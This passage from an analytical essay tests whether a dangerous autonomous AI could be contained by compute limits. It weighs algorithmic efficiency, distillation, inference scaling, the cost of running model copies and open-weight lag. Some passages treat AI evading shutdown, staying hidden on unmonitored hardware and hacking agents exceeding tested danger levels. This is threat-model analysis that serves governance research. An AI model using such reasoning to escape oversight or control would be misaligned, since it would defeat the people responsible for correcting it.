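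If the transformer's lead over the LSTM grows with size, each larger transformer looks more efficient than the last when researchers compare it with an LSTM, even if nobody has invented anything in the meantime. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the same series of models improves by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but not at all when measured against ordinary transformers. Some of what Ho and colleagues measured as progress over time may therefore have come from spending more on compute.

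For a developer stuck at a very small scale, algorithms improved perhaps 20-fold in a decade, by their estimate, less than the 32-fold gain from better hardware. Developers with large budgets gained far more from algorithms. Limits on compute could also slow algorithmic progress itself, according to the same analysis. A defender of the containment argument can therefore say that better algorithms mainly help those who already have the data centres, and that if Dettmers is right about hardware, algorithmic efficiency will stall too.

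The defence is weaker than it looks, because "very small" in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues means about 10¹⁶ FLOP, which a single H100 can do in under half a minute. By that standard, anyone with a few hundred modern chips is a large developer. The developer in the worked example has 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly 80 times the budget at which they calculated the 3,360-fold gain.

The switch from LSTMs also cannot explain what Scher found. The models he compared date from 2023 or later, when nearly all developers used transformers and knew about Chinchilla scaling, yet the compute needed for a given score still fell quickly. The 352-fold estimate is uncertain too, because it is extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters. Ho describes an earlier version of this extrapolation as heroic because it spanned five orders of magnitude. The experiments also left out reinforcement learning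 and changes in training data.

Better data is a likely cause of the recent gains. Millidge (2025) argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of developers' measured progress came from it. Developers used to train on raw web text, but now they filter it heavily and add material that other models wrote for training. Millidge also saw signs that algorithms themselves were starting to contribute more, partly through reinforcement learning. Patel and Han (2026) compared model designs from GPT-2 onwards with text collections from the same years in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They found that the improvement in data mattered more, but they call it naive to conclude that the work on models was much less important.

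If data is the main source of progress, the need for compute protects the leaders less. Good data can be expensive. Surge AI, which supplies it, had revenue of over $1 billion, according to Ho. But a developer with enough money and skill can get good data without a large data centre, and some of the best collections of web text are free to download.

### The access effect and the performance effect

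*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) describes two ways efficiency affects the balance between rich and poor developers. The access effect is that more developers can afford to train a model with a given ability. The performance effect is that every developer can get a better model from the compute it already has.

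If efficiency triples, a developer with 10²⁴ FLOP can train a model that used to take 3 × 10²⁴, which others may have done already. A developer with 10²⁶ FLOP can train one that would have taken 3 × 10²⁶, and if nobody had that much compute before, the model is new. The developers with the most compute therefore usually reach a new ability first, and the others follow. How long the others take depends on how much less compute they have and on the rate of catching up, as in the worked example.

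The performance effect is a problem for the second premise if that premise means nobody will be able to train a dangerous model. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and efficiency at the frontier grows threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. A model that needs a thousand times the compute of today's largest run, with today's methods, would then be about two and a half years away instead of more than four. A millionfold gap would close in about five years instead of eight or nine.

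Much of the recent progress at the frontier seems to have come from greater efficiency. Ho noted in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. McCandlish's account of how little compute most of Anthropic's 2026 models took is consistent with this.

But efficiency at the frontier has probably not been growing tenfold a year for long. Cotra's short-horizon guess was that training transformative AI would take 10³¹ FLOP with 2020 methods. Six years of threefold annual progress would lower this to about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 27 times as much as Grok 4's training run. Tenfold annual progress would lower it to 10²⁵ FLOP, but developers began using more than that some time ago and have not transformed the economy. Either her guess was too low or efficiency at the frontier has been growing much less than tenfold a year.

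The access effect is a problem for the weaker reading of the premise, that only a handful of rich companies and states will be able to train a dangerous model. That may well be true when the first such model appears, but it would stop being true after a few years unless something prevented the methods from spreading or the dangerous ability turned out to need a scale of training that more efficient methods could not replace. The leaders' head start gives everyone else time to prepare defences, but that time is of little use if people assume the compute requirement is permanent.

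### Distillation and the cost of DeepSeek's model

One way to catch up with less compute is distillation, which means training a small model on a large one's outputs. Because the large model has already produced the answers, the small one needs much less training. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from and took about 3% of the compute.

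The 3% does not include the compute for the larger model, because estimates of training compute normally count only the final model. Some of the measured progress in efficiency therefore comes from leaving that compute out. Scher counts distilled models anyway, arguing that existing models will by default help to train later ones. This seems right for the question of who can catch up, since a follower does not have to pay for the leader's training run.

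Distillation does not help anyone reach an ability that no model has yet. One commenter on Scher's post argued that if distillation explains the fast rates, the implications for governance are less dire, because somebody must first do a large training run that governments could watch. That is a fair point, but watching the run helps only if the large model's owner keeps its outputs away from people who might train on them, which would be hard for a company that sells access to millions of customers.

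The best-known case of catching up is the Chinese company DeepSeek. In December 2024, its technical report on a model called V3 put the cost of training at about $5.6 million. The figure startled investors and members of Congress, and many people took it for the cost of the whole project. DeepSeek had multiplied about 2.8 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Those hours covered pretraining, extra training on long texts, and the stages that turn the result into a usable assistant. DeepSeek stated in the report that the figure left out earlier research and the experiments on algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the later training of R1, the reasoning model that made the company famous the next month.

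DeepSeek's published figure probably left out much more compute than it included. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and another estimate that the share was similar at Chinese companies. If DeepSeek's share was also 10%, the compute for its whole programme would have cost around $56 million at the same rental price.

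A newcomer who had to discover DeepSeek's methods would need something like the larger sum, while one who copied them from its published reports would need an amount closer to the smaller one, plus the skill to make them work. By the rule of thumb used earlier, V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. R1 seemed to match OpenAI's o1 within months of o1's release. Ho finds this unsurprising if efficiency improves several-fold a year, especially if DeepSeek used a lot of distillation.

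### Whether finding better methods takes large compute

If only companies with enormous clusters can find better methods, then the people who control those clusters also control how fast the compute requirement falls. OpenAI spends a large share of its compute on experiments, which suggests that finding better methods depends at least partly on having a large cluster. Small experiments can also mislead. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

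In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. An intelligence explosion here means AI improving its own algorithms faster and faster. It could happen without more chips only if extra research labour from AI can replace extra experiments. Whitfill and Wu studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If compute and researchers are good substitutes, the companies should have shifted heavily towards compute as its price fell.

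The elasticity of substitution measures how easily researchers and compute can replace each other. If it is above one, each can largely replace the other, while if it is below one, a shortage of either holds back the whole effort. Whitfill and Wu's basic model gave 2.58, which means researchers can do without much of the compute. Their other model assumes that useful experiments must be nearly as large as the latest training runs, so the same compute allows fewer of them as those runs grow. It gave −0.10, effectively zero, which means extra researchers achieve nothing without extra compute.

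The study has only 27 data points, each for one company in one year, and much of the data is guesswork. For lack of better information, it assumes that every company always spent a third as much compute on research as on training. The estimate that OpenAI spent 90% on experiments suggests a very different ratio. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the results much, but if the ratio changed over the years, the result for near-frontier experiments in particular "could be badly wrong", according to the study.

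Later work has not settled the matter. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu wrote with others, calls their earlier findings inconclusive. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also describes the evidence as mixed. It concludes from the limited data that software alone cannot drive an intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but adds that nobody knows whether they must.

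Past research may also be a poor guide to what people could discover with less compute. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI companies have been expanding their clusters for years, so they have had much more reason to look for methods that work well at large scale than for methods that improve small training runs. If compute stayed scarce, researchers might find more methods that help small runs, as university laboratories with few chips already do to some extent.

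AI systems now do some of this research, which could speed it up, though so far the effect has been limited. In a test by METR, AI agents tried to make the training of a small language model faster. They found cheap improvements quickly, but their progress roughly levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars, while human researchers kept finding more. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would become self-sustaining if each one-point rise on Epoch AI's index of capabilities made research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since early 2025 is 9% per point, based on a survey of Anthropic's engineers that they think exaggerates the benefit, but they also think the figure is rising.

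Even if only the largest companies can discover better methods, smaller developers can use them afterwards. Researchers publish papers and change jobs, and companies such as DeepSeek release their models and descriptions of how they trained them. Keeping the compute requirement high would mean stopping methods from spreading in these ways. Barnett thinks governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research, and that other countries would find compliance hard to verify. Anyone who relies on such restrictions to defend the second premise can no longer say that regulation can wait.

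## What more computing at run time adds

A developer who cannot afford a larger training run can instead let the model compute for longer on each task, which is called inference scaling. This makes the first premise of the containment argument harder to defend, since a model might become dangerous with less training compute than people expect. But it also multiplies the compute needed to run the model, which supports the third premise, that a dangerous model could run only in a few large data centres.

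### Longer reasoning, repeated attempts and teams of agents

The simplest way to use more computing at run time is to have the model reason for longer. A language model does roughly the same amount of work for every token it produces, so a model that answers immediately has little opportunity to work anything out. If it first writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, each new token can build on the earlier ones. The model can split the problem into parts, notice a mistake and try something else. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) describes how accuracy usually rises with the logarithm of the compute, so returns diminish much as they do in training.

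Another form is to make many attempts and keep the best. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If attempts are independent, a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, and a 99% chance in 500. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model that misunderstands a problem tends to misunderstand it every time.

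The developer also needs a way to pick out the successful attempt. Automatic tests can do this for a computer program, and proof-checking software can do it for a mathematical proof. Without such a check, the developer can take the most common answer, but if the model is right only 1% of the time, that answer will usually be wrong. An AI that tries to break into a computer can check whether it got in, but not whether it has gone undetected.

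Developers can also combine the two forms by having the model follow several lines of reasoning at once, drop the weak ones and extend the promising ones.

Several agents can also work together, with one copy of a model dividing up the job and others doing the parts. Anthropic's research tool, which works this way, uses 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent and 15 times as many as an ordinary chat, according to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*. Epoch attributes many of the improvements from such systems simply to the extra tokens. It also helps that each copy has to keep track of only its own part of the work. Results so far are uneven. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Wilson Lin of the coding company Cursor describes a swarm of agents that built a web browser from scratch. The browser showed that the approach could work but was far from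 polished.

### How models learned to use the extra time

Extra computing at run time did little for older language models. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues explain that these models often produced poor output and had trouble with long texts, so developers got more from improving a model than from asking it for more weak answers.

Reinforcement learning changed this. The developer gives the model problems with checkable answers, such as competition mathematics, and the model makes many attempts at each. A program checks the final answers and adjusts the weights to make reasoning like that in the successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to show the model how to reason. Habits such as checking a result or abandoning a dead end lead to more correct answers, so they become more common, and the reasoning gets longer.

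In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, tried to separate the effects of better reasoning and longer reasoning. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early reasoning model, with the model he assumed Anthropic had built it from. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the score rose by 34 percentage points. The gain was only 6 points when both models used the same number of tokens, and the other 28 came from reasoning up to 30 times as long. Across three tests, longer reasoning accounted for between 63% and 92% of the gain. Ord compared only one pair of models, and researchers at Epoch AI had earlier put the share at about half.

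Ord then argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that further reinforcement learning (RL) is a very inefficient way to use compute. In OpenAI's published results for its model o1, about 100 times as much inference raised the score on a mathematics test from 20% to 80%. He calculated that the same improvement would take 10,000 times as much RL. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that he based this estimate on a chart with few points and no numbers on its horizontal axis, and that newer training methods may do much better. It accepts his main observation that RL helps largely by letting models make good use of longer outputs.

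Models learn to benefit from extra time through training, but adding this ability took little compute. Ord estimates that the first reasoning models took only about 1% more training compute than the models they were built on. A fairly small developer could probably give an open-weight model the same ability.

### The exchange rate between training and inference

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute on each request usually cuts the training compute a developer needs by a factor of about 100. Beyond that, the gains usually level off. They continue for longer in mathematics and coding, where using 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more compute on each request can cut training compute by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

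Villalobos and David Atkinson inferred these figures from other people's experiments in an analysis published at Epoch AI in 2023, before the first reasoning models. In one example, making ten times as many attempts helped a code-writing model about as much as five times the training compute would have. In another, a thousand times the inference compute helped slightly more than a hundred times the training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the experiments were not designed to measure an exchange rate between the two and that the rate could differ for other tasks.

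The baseline for measuring extra inference compute is also unclear. They put normal inference compute for a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP at about 10¹¹ FLOP per request. But at 20 training tokens per parameter, such a model has about 90 billion parameters and uses about 1.8 × 10¹¹ FLOP to process a single token. An answer of a few thousand tokens is therefore already more than three orders of magnitude above their baseline. An ordinary reasoning model may have used up most of the available saving if the exchange rate is measured from one token, whereas the saving is still available if the rate is measured from a typical answer.

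The newest measurement is from *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), a fellowship project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute mentored by Barnett. Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by training compute and compared how many tokens they used to score 70% on a test of graduate-level science questions. Models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP used 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP used 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla describes the gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, but the two token counts differ only 14-fold. Smaller models also use fewer FLOP per token, so the difference in run-time FLOP is probably smaller still.

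Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, counts each order of magnitude of extra inference as 0.7 orders of magnitude of extra training. The rule fits these results fairly well.

| Estimate | Kind of task | Extra inference | Training compute it replaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pistillo and Villalobos | Most tasks | 100–1,000× | About 100× |
| Pistillo and Villalobos | Mathematics and coding | 100,000–1,000,000× | 1,000–10,000× |
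| Ord | Most tasks | 1,000× | About 125× |
| Ruiloba Portilla | Science questions | 14–25× | 10× |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ord based his rule partly on the same 2023 analysis. Ruiloba Portilla's data are newer but limited. The training compute of most closed models is an estimate, the tests mostly cover science, mathematics and coding, and the analysis leaves out repeated attempts, which may be the way of using run-time compute that can use the most of it.

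In every half-year period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores stopped rising once models had used a certain number of tokens, although that number has generally grown. Training compute still mattered, because models with more of it scored higher at every inference budget.

Extra computing at run time may also be least able to make up for a smaller model on the hardest tasks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about nine times as much compute to train as gpt-oss-20b. On a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token as the smaller one did. On an easier test of using tools to serve customers, the smaller model gained more. Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model tended to have this advantage on harder tests. Operating autonomously in dangerous ways is presumably harder than any of these tests, so extra tokens might help a small model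 little there. But the comparison covers only two models, and it calculates each model's gain per token from only two settings.

*The Inference Gap*, a 2026 conference poster by Caparelli Piochi, cites the match between DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o1 as evidence that training compute no longer predicts ability. This is weak evidence that run-time compute can be traded for training compute, because o1 also reasons at length and OpenAI has not published its training compute. R1 may just have been trained more efficiently. The poster also mentions a more relevant result, that small models with extra reasoning can outperform models 14 times their size running at standard settings.

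### A worked example

Suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP normally uses 10¹⁵ FLOP, or about 5,500 tokens, on a task. Its developer raises this a thousandfold, to 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the model then does the task as well as one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. For most tasks, a thousandfold increase over a typical answer is at the high end of Pistillo and Villalobos's range for the extra run-time computing needed. The larger model would have about ten times as many parameters, so it would use 10¹⁶ FLOP on the same task.

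The developer has saved the difference in training compute but pays extra on every task. The saving runs out after

n = (10²⁶ − 10²⁴) / (10¹⁸ − 10¹⁶) = 10⁸ tasks

A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could handle 100 million tasks in a day, so a company expecting that much use would do better to train the larger model. Someone who needs only a thousand difficult tasks done would use 10²¹ FLOP on them, a thousandth of the computing used to train the small model, and would avoid a training run 100 times as large.

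Those thousand tasks need little hardware. Two H100s have enough memory for the small model. At 10% of their peak speed, they would take five seconds for a normal task and 83 minutes for an extended one. They would finish all thousand extended tasks in about two months, and 120 chips would finish them in a day, if the work is mostly separate attempts that can run in parallel. A single long chain of thought is harder to speed up because each token depends on the ones before it.

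This is a serious problem for the first premise. If success depends on a few critical tasks, such as finding a way into one particular network, a model can perform well above the level suggested by its training compute, without needing a large data centre. Testers could also miss the danger. Caparelli Piochi gives the example of an AI hacking agent that scores below the danger level at a standard budget, but exceeds it when its operator lets it reason for longer, search the web and try one attack after another.

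The same numbers support the third premise when a model has to perform at its best all the time. To do extended tasks as fast as it normally does ordinary ones, the small model would need 2,000 H100s instead of two, while the larger model would need about 20. The small model is cheaper to train but needs about 100 times as much hardware to run at the same level. It could run more slowly on less hardware, but an AI that takes 83 minutes over each decision would struggle against opponents who react in seconds.

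Even so, 2,000 chips is far fewer than the 35,000 needed to train the imaginary one-trillion-parameter model. An agent might need far fewer still, because it can save the extra compute for the steps that matter. Ord points out that developers cannot tailor training compute to the task in this way. If one step in a hundred needs the thousandfold increase, the average compute per step rises only elevenfold, and 22 chips would be enough. But the model would have to recognise those steps, which takes the kind of judgement that METR found lacking in the models it tested.

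Rising compute bills for AI agents don't necessarily mean that advanced autonomy will need enormous hardware, because the agents may just be doing larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a week-long job also costs more than an hour-long one when a person does it. In Redwood's view, only an increase in AI's cost relative to the human cost should count as inference scaling. Redwood suspected that most progress in 2025 did not depend on such an increase, though it illustrated the point with made-up data. This matters for containment because an agent that operates for months may use a great deal of compute in total while running on only a few chips at any moment.

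### Ord's analysis and the GovAI report

In early 2025, Ord published his analysis of what inference scaling means for governance. In October he published a revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), as a technical report of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Since he wrote both, their agreement is not independent confirmation, but the changes show which claims he became less sure of.

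Both versions give reasons to think that expensive inference would slow dangerous AI down. The chips that train a frontier model can normally run a vast number of copies of it afterwards, "millions" by Amodei's estimate. If each copy needs 100 times as much inference, the same chips can run only 1% as many. The first AI systems to match people might cost more than people do, which would give researchers and governments time to study them. Stolen or downloaded weights would also be worth less, because whoever has them must still pay to run the model.

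Both versions also include a point that is much less helpful to a defender of containment, which is that a company can divide inference among many sites, whereas training works best with all the chips in one place. The strongest behaviour might therefore need a lot of hardware but not a large data centre. Ord concludes that governments would find it harder to track frontier models by watching the largest data centres, and the GovAI report adds that checks on the customers of computing companies and limits on chip exports would probably become less effective.

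Both also give the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10,000 times the normal inference compute and performs like one trained with 10²⁷. Ord's rule gives 10²⁶·⁸, since 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. Ruiloba Portilla doubts a jump this large is possible, because performance levels off too soon. Ord acknowledges the plateaus but says companies are quickly finding ways past them. OpenAI's o3, for instance, used 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model. The jump from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ seems plausible for mathematics and coding, but there is little evidence for it on other tasks.

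The versions differ mainly in how far Ord takes these points. In the original, he says that inference scaling would make stolen weights less valuable and open-weight models less dangerous, and that it threatens to break the whole approach of regulating models by their training compute, a measure that mostly ignores inference. In the revision, he says only that it makes the weights "somewhat" less important and the regulation more complicated. He also added an exception for a thief who wants good answers to a few questions, such as how to make a biological weapon. Such a thief does not need to run the model at scale, and inference scaling increases the number of models that are good enough. The containment argument does not cover human misuse, but the same reasoning applies to an AI with a few critical tasks of its own.

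The GovAI report also argues for keeping limits based on training compute, because the models with the most training will probably still be the most capable, and extra inference helps them too. Ruiloba Portilla's results support this more moderate position.

Neither version depends on inference growing indefinitely. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, from February 2026, Ord wrote that every kind of compute scaling needs exponentially growing inputs to produce steady gains, so none can continue forever.

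### Whether distillation removes the running cost

A developer might use extra inference to improve a model's answers, then train a new model to give those answers without the extra inference (distillation). Ord describes repeating this process by giving the new model extra inference in turn.

Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero shows how well this can work. It started with a neural network that knew nothing about Go. For every move, the program called the network thousands of times to explore possible continuations. After each 25,000 games against itself, it trained the network to predict the moves this search had chosen and the winner. Within three days, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days, its rating with the search was 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players.

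Without the search, the final network had a rating of 3,055, roughly that of a human professional. Distillation had therefore let the network play at a professional level without exploring any continuations at run time. The program's best play still required the search. The full program was rated 2,130 points higher, so by the usual rating formula the network alone would win about five games in a million against it.

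Nobody has publicly shown a comparable loop for general-purpose language models. Go has clear rules and a clear winner, which a plan for staying hidden lacks. The GovAI report treats the lack of success by October 2025 as a reason for doubt, which the original version did not mention. Ruiloba Portilla argued in August 2026 that the preconditions were in place, partly because companies now train smaller models on more data, so generating training material takes less computing power. But public data cannot show whether any company is running such a loop.

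Ordinary distillation and more concise reasoning already make models' existing abilities cheaper to run. According to Epoch AI, one OpenAI model used 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, in April 2025, and another used only 5 million to reach about the same score that December. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold increase in running cost would disappear in three to four years, although part of the fall comes from cheaper chips rather than less computation.

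Epoch AI adds that heavily distilled models seem more brittle, that benchmarks may overstate how good they are, and that very small models may never have strong general abilities as agents. Brittleness is probably a greater handicap for an AI evading a shutdown than for one answering test questions, because those trying to shut it down can put it in situations its training did not cover.

Distillation also moves some of the computation from run time back into training. In the worked example, producing ten million extended answers to train on would take 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the small model's original training compute but only a tenth of the larger model's. It is unknown whether ten million would be enough. If they were, the developer would do that computation once, and anyone who later obtained the new weights could run the model on a few chips. The large amount of computing power needed to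 run the strongest behaviour would then support the third premise only until somebody distilled that behaviour.

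## What it costs to run a copy of an advanced model

Simple arithmetic can test the third premise of the containment argument, that a dangerous model could run only in a few large data centres. A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the memory of the chips running it. The memory they need is

bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Developers mostly train models with 16 bits per parameter. Anyone who has the weights can then round them to 8 or 4 bits, which engineers call quantisation. Rounding to 4 bits usually does little harm, but going much further makes the output noticeably worse. A model with one trillion parameters takes 2 TB at 16 bits, 1 TB at 8 bits and 500 GB at 4 bits. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the 4-bit version needs at least seven of them. A model with 27 billion parameters takes 13.5 GB at 4 bits and fits on one gaming card.

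### Overhead and models that use part of their weights

The chips need memory for the KV cache as well as the language model's weights. The cache stores intermediate results for every token the model has read or written, so that the model does not have to compute them again. It grows with the length of the text.

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how large a model fits on Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 GB of memory. A model with 27 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each takes 14.6 GB, including some numbers needed to undo the rounding. The cache for a text of 8,000 tokens takes about 7 GB and the software about 2 GB, which almost fills the card. The newer RTX 5090, with 32 GB, has room for about 40 billion parameters. At 20,000 tokens, which some reasoning models average per answer, the cache would grow to about 16 GB, and the RTX 5090 would have room for only about 25 billion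 parameters.

Many of the largest models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released as an open-weight model in April 2026, has one trillion weights but uses 32 billion per token. A small part of the network selects which groups of weights, called experts, will process each token. All the experts still have to be in memory, because the next token may need different ones. At 4 bits per weight, they take up about 520 GB, and Local AI Master, a website about running models on one's own hardware, lists a machine with eight H100 GPUs as suitable.

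The design saves time. To produce a token, the chips must read every weight they use from memory, and when a model serves one user, this usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Eight H100s can read about 27 TB a second in total. If K2.6 used all its weights for every token, they could produce at most about 50 tokens a second for that user. Because it uses only about a thirtieth of its weights for each token, the limit is about 30 times higher, though other delays keep the actual speed well below that.

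Several copies can also share one set of weights, since each needs only its own cache. On eight H100s, K2.6 leaves about 120 GB free. If each copy's cache took 7 GB, as in Epoch AI's example, about 17 copies could run at once. The actual number depends on the model's design and the length of the texts, but extra copies cost very little until the memory is full.

### Renting and buying the hardware

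Renting an H100 cost $2 to $12 an hour in 2026, according to Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (2026, updated that November). One market median was $3.39. Amazon charged $5.97, or about $48 for a server of eight, according to the October 2026 update of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025). Buying an H100 cost $25,000 to $35,000 in July 2026, not including a server, according to Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026). Eight would cost $200,000 to $280,000, which would rent the same number for 10 to 14 months at the median price.

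The table uses that median and assumes that people rent H100s in servers of eight.

| Model | Memory for weights | Hardware for one copy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters, 4 bits | 13.5 GB | One gaming card | Under $2,500 to buy (2025) |
| 1 trillion, 4 bits | 500 GB | 8 H100s | $20,000 a month |
| 1 trillion, 8 bits | 1 TB | 16 H100s | $40,000 a month |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion, mostly 4 bits | 1.56 TB | 24 H100s | $59,000 a month |
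| Hypothetical, 32 trillion, 4 bits | 16 TB | 256 H100s | $630,000 a month |
| Hypothetical, 32 trillion, 8 bits | 32 TB | 512 H100s | $1.3 million a month |

Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's model from July 2026, leads the open-weight models on one independent index, according to Thunder Compute, which rents out AI chips. The hypothetical model described earlier has a thousand times the training compute of the imaginary one-trillion-parameter model and about 32 times the parameters.

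A small company could afford to run any of the existing models in the table. The hypothetical model would be too expensive for most people, but the 512 H100s it needs would be a tiny part of the world's supply. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped AI chips with the computing power of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That is nearly 4,000 times as much, though most of those chips went to very large data centres.

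The third premise is therefore false for models of the size people can download in 2026. The requirements of the best closed models can only be guessed, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their models' parameter counts. But those models would have to be enormously larger than K3 for one copy to need a large data centre. Barnett considers it "very likely" that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on a cluster that nobody monitors.

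AI companies' per-token prices understate the cost of running a single copy. A company that serves many users at once reads the model's weights from memory once and uses them for everyone's next token, which spreads the hardware cost across users. If one copy of K2.6 had eight H100s to itself, at $27 an hour in total, and produced 60 tokens a second, a million tokens would cost about $125. Moonshot AI charges $15 per million output tokens for the much larger K3. Someone running a single copy in secret would have to pay closer to $125 per million tokens, or find enough work for many copies.

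### How fast the price of a fixed ability falls

Epoch AI measured how the price of matching a given test score changed up to early 2025. For each score, it fitted a trend to the prices of models that were cheaper than any earlier model that did as well. The price of matching GPT-3 on a test of general knowledge fell from $60 per million tokens in November 2021 to $0.07 in October 2024, or about tenfold a year. Matching GPT-4 on graduate-level science questions became 40 times cheaper each year. Across six tests and a range of scores, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold.

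The largest of these numbers are poor guides to the future because they come from trends that began after January 2024, and some rest on only four models released within a few months. The price of matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the science questions fell about 33-fold, from $6.00 to $0.18, in less than eight months, which Epoch AI's trend line extrapolates to 400-fold a year. The cost of running the whole test, which also depends on how many tokens a model uses, fell at half that rate. Epoch AI left reasoning models out of the price comparison because they use so many more tokens.

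Later estimates of the fall in prices are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts it at five- to tenfold a year, in line with Epoch AI's more recent estimate. In research the paper cites, the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.2-fold on a harder set. One plausible reason is that developers can teach a small model a narrow, well-tested skill, while harder problems still need a larger model or longer reasoning. Cheaper hardware and smaller models both help lower prices. Thinner profit margins may too, though Epoch AI found no clear evidence of that.

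Token prices have fallen much more slowly when measured by class of model rather than at a fixed performance score. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that they halved every 1.1 years for economy models (a 1.9-fold fall per year) and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones (1.6-fold). An economy model of 2026 is far better than one from 2023, so customers have received much of the progress as better models at similar prices.

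For the third premise, the fall in memory requirements matters more than the fall in price, because memory determines how many chips a copy needs. The evidence for this fall comes mostly from individual cases. Epoch AI lists the June 2023 version of GPT-4 at an estimated 1.8 trillion parameters. A year later, Google released Gemma 2, with 27 billion. Gemma 2 scored 36% on the science questions, compared with GPT-4's 31%, and people rated its answers slightly higher in blind comparisons. By these two measures, the memory needed to match GPT-4 fell from about 900 GB to less than 15 GB, with both models stored at 4 bits per parameter.

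### How soon other people can run it

Lower running costs help only people who can get the model's weights. The companies with the best models keep the weights private, so most people have to wait until somebody releases an open-weight model about as good.

Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average only four months behind the best closed ones on its index of capabilities, which combines many tests. Its previous estimate, for 2023 to October 2025, was three months. Both figures use a generous definition of catching up. Epoch AI repeatedly recalculated the scores from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as level if it scored higher at least 5% of the time. When it required a higher score outright, the 2026 gap grew to six months.

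Hacking is more relevant to dangerous autonomy than most of the skills in that index. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which put open models four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. The best open model tested was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. On short tasks, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which an expert would need about 20 hours to complete, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. The simulated network had no defenders, so the result is weak evidence of how well either model could stay hidden.

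CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but that it was significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. By October, its successor GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. So the gap on hacking seems to have been fairly stable since early 2026.

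Open models also did the work for less. An attempt at the simulated attack used up to 100 million tokens, which cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but $85 would pay for about 70 of its attempts. In another test, Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 study security fixes for Firefox that users had not yet received. The model turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

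Z.ai has kept up to this extent with far less compute than its rivals. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as Z.ai and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, combined. Having less compute may explain why the two companies trail, but so far they are only months behind.

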